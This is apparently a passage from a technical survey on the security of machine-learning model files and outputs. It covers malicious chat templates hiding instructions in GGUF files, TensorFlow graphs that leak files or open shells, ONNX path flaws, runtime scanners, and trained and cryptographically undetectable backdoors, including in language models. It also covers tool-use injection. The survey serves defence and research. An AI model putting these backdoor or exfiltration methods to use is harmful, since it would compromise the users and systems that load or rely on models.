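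These were demonstrations by researchers, some of whom work for a security company, and they did not report finding such templates in use. The attack does look easy, though. An attacker needs only a copy of a popular model and an account on a model-sharing site, and doesn't have to train anything or have access to the victim's computer. Many users already get their models from strangers, because the original developers usually release full-precision weights and leave volunteers to make the smaller GGUF versions.

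The usual defences do little against this attack. The template runs no forbidden operation, so a sandbox has nothing to block. Hugging Face's scanners did not flag the altered files. Designers could follow LangSec's principle of minimal power and stop templates from examining the text of messages, which would remove the trigger. But some templates may have good reasons to examine it, and an attacker could make the hidden instruction permanent, though the attack would then be easier to detect.

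Checking templates against known copies seems more promising. In April 2026, Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face but only 3,130 different chat templates. Reviewing that many short programs would be tedious but possible, and a loader could then warn users about any template not on a list of reviewed templates. The list would need constant updating, because developers release new models and correct old templates.

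Fogel and colleagues point out that the template's position could also be useful for defence. A developer could put safety instructions there, where a user's message cannot remove them.

### How many models use each format

Sources differ on how widely people use safetensors. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a survey of two million models on Hugging Face, found the format in only 6.6% of those released with weights. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) repeats that figure as a sign of slow adoption. Hugging Face, however, calls safetensors the default format on its site.

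The 6.6% figure is hard to reconcile with the survey of popular models by Kellas and colleagues, in which only about a fifth relied on pickle alone. The larger survey includes vast numbers of models that almost nobody downloads, which may explain some of the gap but perhaps not all. Kellas and colleagues also identified formats by file extension and counted every ".bin" file as a pickle, although any kind of binary file can have that extension. The popular models are the better guide to risk because far more people load them.

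GGUF dominates a narrower field, quantised models. Fogel and colleagues found it in about 180,000 Hugging Face repositories and estimated that it accounts for 89.5% of the quantised models there. These repositories typically have around ten GGUF files each, often the same model at different levels of precision.

Guo (2026) presented a study in October 2026 designed to follow such changes. It takes a snapshot of 10,000 Hugging Face models at each of 39 points in time, covering 56,533 distinct models in all, and tracks 41 formats. The number of formats matters because a program that accepts several of them needs a safe parser for each. Ollama, for instance, accepts both GGUF and safetensors, and tells them apart by the file's extension or, if there is none, by the first few bytes.

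## Computation graphs and learned weights

Some model file formats store a computation graph as well as weights. The graph lists the operations that turn an input into an output. A loader can therefore parse a file without error and still run something harmful, depending on which operations the format allows.

### TensorFlow graphs that use files and networks

SavedModel, TensorFlow's own format, is a folder that holds a graph, the weights and any extra files the model needs. Besides mathematical operations, the saved graph can include TensorFlow operations for loading training data, printing messages and finding errors.

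In their security policy, TensorFlow's developers describe models as programs and advise users to treat an untrusted graph as arbitrary code and run it in a sandbox. They do not count a memory error as a vulnerability if only a malicious model can trigger it. This is consistent with treating models as programs, because such a model could do harm without the error, but it leaves all the protection to the user.

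In *My model is malware to you*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) investigated what an attacker could do with these operations. They identified 1,083 functions that TensorFlow 2.15 can save as part of a model, then used a language model to classify what each could do. They used 20 of these functions to build four attacks, which leaked a file, exposed the victim's network address, ran arbitrary code and opened a shell. Hugging Face, TensorFlow Hub and the scanner ModelScan detected none of the attacks.

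Nabeel and Starov (2025), in *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs*, gave the search to an AI agent. It read the source code of TensorFlow 2.18, picked out the functions that TensorFlow saves, and consulted the documentation and the web to judge whether each could read a file, write a file, send data or receive it. Nabeel and Starov give no total, but they list seven examples that people had checked by hand. Most have an innocent purpose:

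| What an attacker needs | Operation | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file | FixedLengthRecordDatasetV2 | Creating a dataset from a file |
| Write a file | PrintV2 | Printing messages, which it can also add to a file |
| Send data | DebugIdentity | Sending values to a debugging tool |

In one demonstration, a toy model multiplies a number by five. When someone asks it for a prediction, its graph also reads a private file and sends the contents to the attacker. In the other, the graph downloads a malicious program. The researchers had no TensorFlow operation that would start the program, so the graph adds it to a settings file that the computer runs later. Both attacks happen when someone uses the model, so a defence that monitors only loading would miss them.

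A list of forbidden operations does not work well here, because harmless models need many of the same ones. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, ran newer scanners on the four attacks by Zhu's team. ModelScan now flagged two and another scanner flagged all four, but both gave identical warnings for harmless models that contained the same operations. Nabeel and Starov suggest asking a language model to look for suspicious sequences, such as listing a folder, reading a file and sending data, but they do not report how often this works.

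### Watching a model run

Ali and Case built ModelShield, a tool that runs the model on made-up inputs, records every request to the operating system, and traces each request back to the model operation that caused it. It then compares the requests with 195 patterns of attack. Reading a password file triggers a warning only if something harmful follows, such as sending the contents to another computer. ModelShield caught all four TensorFlow attacks.

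It also scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three sites in the spring of 2026 and found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face, including the fake Qwen2 model with a reverse shell. None of the 41 was a TensorFlow graph; most were pickles or other files that can contain pickles. This suggests that attackers still prefer the easier method, but TensorFlow and Keras models made up only 0.8% of the sample, so the scan had few chances to find a graph attack.

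Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, the Milan researchers who had examined Keras and Skops, used an allowlist instead. In *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026), they observed that models make few kinds of request to the operating system, and that these are predictable at each stage of loading, use and training. Their tool flags any other request. It detected every attack they tried, including the four TensorFlow ones, and raised almost no false alarms on about 78,000 files from Hugging Face.

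Both tools can detect only what happens during the test. A graph that does harm only on a certain date or with an unusual input will look harmless the rest of the time, as some Excel 4.0 macros did when analysts ran them on the wrong day.

### ONNX's smaller set of operations

An ONNX graph can use only predefined operators, but these include loops and conditions, so it can do elaborate calculations. Pickle is roughly the opposite, since it can calculate very little but can call almost any Python function. ONNX's restriction makes it much safer for the host but also excludes some models. Digregorio and colleagues note that many scikit-learn models cannot yet be converted.

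ONNX (2026) aims to parse untrusted files without memory errors, but loading a model does not check that its graph follows the specification. The user has to run a separate checker, which may still accept invalid operations. The developers do not yet consider ONNX's reference program for running models safe for production use with untrusted inputs. LangSec researchers would want the graph fully checked before anything used it.

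ONNX models can also keep tensors in separate files, and a malicious model can misuse the references to those files. HiddenLayer's *ONNX Vulnerability Report* (2024) describes a flaw, CVE-2024-27318, that let a reference lead outside the model's folder to other files on the computer. ONNX now checks the paths, but its *External Data Security* explains that a file can appear to be in the right folder but be a link to a private file elsewhere. Keras had a similar problem with HDF5.

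A graph can do harm even if it uses only permitted operators and its own tensors. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT ONNX 200* describes graphs with an extra path that stays inactive until the input contains a trigger, then changes the model's output. The computer running the model is unharmed, but the person using the model gets a wrong answer. An attacker can do the same by changing only the weights.

### What weights can do by themselves

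Weights rarely give an attacker a way to take over the host, but they can if a program uses a saved value for something other than calculation. In an example from TensorFlow, a program builds a file path from text stored with the weights, so someone who changes the text can change which file the program opens.

Changing what the model does is much easier. Suppose someone trains a spam filter on thousands of correctly labelled emails, plus a hundred spam emails that contain an odd phrase and are labelled "not spam". The finished filter will probably work normally but let through any spam that contains the phrase. This is a trained backdoor. The altered chat templates that Fogel and colleagues tested had a similar effect, but anyone could read the added lines. A trained backdoor may be spread across millions of numbers that mean little individually.

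When such a backdoor activates, the inference engine still multiplies and adds as its developers intended, so a tool that watches for suspicious requests to the operating system will not detect the attack. Digregorio and colleagues explicitly exclude these attacks from their study.

An attacker can also plant a backdoor in a model by exploiting bugs in how machine-learning tools read model files, as Hussain describes in *Incubated Machine Learning Exploits*. Hussain's team made polyglot files, which are valid in more than one format, and ambiguous files, which different programs can interpret differently. With an ambiguous file, a tester might examine a clean model while the inference engine loads one with a backdoor from the same file. A strict parser would help here, but it could not detect a backdoor that someone had trained into the weights before saving them.

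### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors cannot be detected efficiently. In its example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested.

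A model can be trained honestly or by a method that plants a backdoor. The backdoor is called undetectable if no efficient algorithm, given the finished model, can identify which method produced it noticeably more often than chance. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

One of their constructions works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model checks whether part of the application is a valid signature for the rest, and changes its decision if it is. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application that the original and altered models treat differently. This guarantee applies only if the bank cannot look inside the model, where it might notice the signature check.

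Another construction hides the backdoor even from a bank that has the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. It works only for certain simple models whose training starts with random numbers. The company follows the training procedure exactly but picks those numbers to contain a hidden pattern. In one version, the numbers vary slightly more in one secret direction than in others. Detecting this requires solving a problem called Sparse PCA, and researchers believe no efficient algorithm can do so when the pattern is faint enough. The other version relies on the difficulty of lattice problems, which also underlie newer forms of encryption.

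### Later results

The 2022 proof for visible weights did not cover the deep networks that people mostly use. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues extended it to existing image classifiers. Their attack adds a hidden pattern to the model's final layers and covers it with random noise. They proved that distinguishing the backdoored model from a clean one with only the noise added is at least as hard as Sparse PCA. On a standard set of small photographs, the backdoor worked more than 93% of the time. The models' accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and a user who knew the original accuracy might notice the larger drops.

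Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out a serious weakness in one of the 2022 backdoor constructions to Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, who described it in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026). Someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even better than those the key provides, so the backdoor, though hidden, gives its owner no special power.

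Bogdanov and colleagues give a construction that fixes this for deep networks under three conditions. The first layer must compress the input using fixed random numbers, the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range. The trainer can then change any input a lot while barely changing the output. If the first layer turns *n* numbers into *m*, even a test with unlimited computing power can beat guessing by at most about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring smaller factors. For 10,000 numbers compressed into 100, that is about 0.1. The trainer's advantage over everyone else grows roughly as 2^(*n*/*m*), or about 2^100 in this example.

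Neither result covers language models. Bogdanov and colleagues mention an earlier construction that does, but it depends on a way of disguising programs that is far too inefficient to use.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) showed that the most common way of planting backdoors in language models cannot give this kind of protection. If an attacker adds only mislabelled examples to the training data, the training procedure has to learn the trigger rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too, so any rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to install. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction.

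Kaneko's result does not contradict the 2022 theorem, in which the attacker tampers with the random numbers or the model itself. Kaneko's result also assumes that the defender already has enough examples of the trigger. Someone who has just downloaded a model usually has none, so the result is more useful after an attack than before one.

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. In the 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues suggested adding random noise to each input to disrupt the trigger, but this works only if the defender knows roughly how much the attacker changes an input. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) instead uses known properties of the correct answers. Suppose the correct answer is always three times the input, and a user wants the answer for 5. The user can pick a random number, say 42, add it to 5, ask the model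 about 47 and 42, and subtract 126 from 141 to get 15. The model never receives 5, so 5 cannot act as a trigger. This method doesn't work for tasks such as replying to an email, where the correct answers follow no comparable rule.

### Undecidable and infeasible

These theorems resemble the LangSec argument about undecidable formats, since both rule out a perfect inspector. But extra time does not help with an undecidable question, whereas a backdoored model is finite, and for most of these constructions an exhaustive search could reveal the tampering but would take too long to be practical. The conclusion that detection is impractical also depends on unproven assumptions, so a better algorithm could overturn it, while the halting problem has been proven undecidable.

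The backdoor theorems are worse for the defender in another respect, because they apply to typical models made by the attacker's method. Undecidability guarantees only that some files will defeat any given checker, and most real files may be easy to check.

A PDF viewer can refuse files with scripts, but a model is useless without its weights. A user can instead seek assurance about how the model was made. To defend against the 2022 attack on random numbers, the bank could supply the numbers itself and demand proof that the company used them correctly. That would be expensive, and Goldwasser and colleagues point out that it helps much less when the bank also needs the company's expertise to design the training.

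### Is there a weird machine in the weights?

Dullien defines a weird machine by how a program departs from the machine its developers intended. The developers of an inference engine intended it to carry out certain calculations with whatever numbers the file contains. A backdoored model makes the engine carry out those same calculations, so the engine never enters a weird state.

The model is a harder case because nobody has fully specified what it should do. Its developers have training examples and a way to score its answers, but these don't define the correct output for almost any other input. Without a full specification, Dullien's distinction between sane and weird states has no clear meaning, so researchers who study backdoors have to use narrower standards. Goldwasser and colleagues compare the model with one that was trained honestly, while Choudhary and colleagues call a classifier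 clean if it does its task and has no planted trigger.

A trained backdoor also differs from the computer in FORCEDENTRY because the attacker designs it. NSO had to discover what it could build from operations that other people had written for drawing pages. Training a backdoor is more like writing a malicious macro. The networks studied by Bogdanov and colleagues come closer to a weird machine, because even honestly trained ones map some pairs of very different inputs to almost identical outputs. These pairs are unintended, and nobody can find them efficiently unless the trainer planted a key.

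### Code or data

Weights can arguably be treated as code because they determine what the engine does, much as bytecode determines what an interpreter does. Two models with the same graph but different weights can behave completely differently. Although GGUF files mainly hold numbers, llama.cpp's maintainers advise users to run models from unknown developers in a sandbox.

The argument for treating learned weights as data is that ordinary weights cannot refer to a function, open a file or connect to a network. The engine that runs the model performs much the same operations whatever the weights are, and it produces only numbers. A safetensors loader can check nearly everything about the weights that matters to the host's security.

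Both arguments are sound, but they leave out the program that receives the output. If that program displays the output as a score from 0 to 1, a backdoor can only make the score wrong, but if it runs the output as a command, a backdoor can do whatever the command can. The last view, that the danger of weights depends on what their outputs can trigger, is therefore the most useful one for deciding how to protect a computer. Even a simple output can do harm. The backdoor in the bank's model could cost the bank a lot of money, although the model answers only yes or no.

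Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* tells developers to assume that anyone who controls part of a model's input controls all of its output. Passing untrusted data through a model therefore does not make it safe. Developers must either parse the output in a sandbox or restrict it to simple types, such as a list of numbers. The same precautions make sense for untrusted weights, because whoever made them may also control the output.

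The guidelines also warn that software for running models may include parsers for images, audio or video, and that these parsers need their own sandbox. If a model accepts images and the image decoder has a flaw like the one in WebP, an attacker might not have to alter the weights.

### LangSec for model outputs

*AI Security is a LangSec Problem* (von Hippel and Miyazono, 2025) applies LangSec to two common uses of language models. One is structured output, where a model writes JSON or a similar format for another program to read. The other is tool use, where the model's text names a tool, such as a database search, and a program then runs it. At one company that routes requests to language models, 21.2% of requests involved structured output and 32.7% involved tools.

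Developers usually add features to the parsers for structured output as needed, and run the parsers alongside the rest of the application without a sandbox. An attacker who can influence the model, through its prompt or its training data, might get it to write text that exploits a flaw in the parser, which would be an ordinary parser attack carried out through the model. Von Hippel and Miyazono treat this mainly as a risk and report no real attacks that use it.

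The tools a model uses are already easier to attack. If a program sends a model's database commands straight to the database, a malicious prompt can lead to the same kind of injection attack that has affected websites for decades. Von Hippel and Miyazono recommend first making the commands conform to a small, safe language, as Patterson's Dejector did in 2005. In another attack they describe, hidden characters create a parser differential between a person and a model, so the two read the same settings file differently and the model then writes malicious code.

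A program can also enforce a grammar while the model generates output. At each step, the program allows only tokens that could lead to valid output, using a stack to track nested brackets. If the program applies the grammar correctly, even a backdoored model cannot produce malformed JSON.

A grammar can guarantee that a payment order is well formed, but not that the money goes to the right person. Poll made the same objection to LangSec's focus on parser bugs. Von Hippel and Miyazono suggest adding richer rules, such as a ban on deleting records or a limit on how often a tool can run. Their most general rules could be any condition a programmer can write, which would bring back the problem of undecidability. When rules are too hard to enforce, they suggest a sandbox, such as a temporary copy of the database for the model to use.

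Checking each step separately may also miss an attack that depends on how the steps fit together. *Weird Machine Compositors* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes chains of correctly working programs that form a weird machine because each program trusts the text it receives from the previous one.
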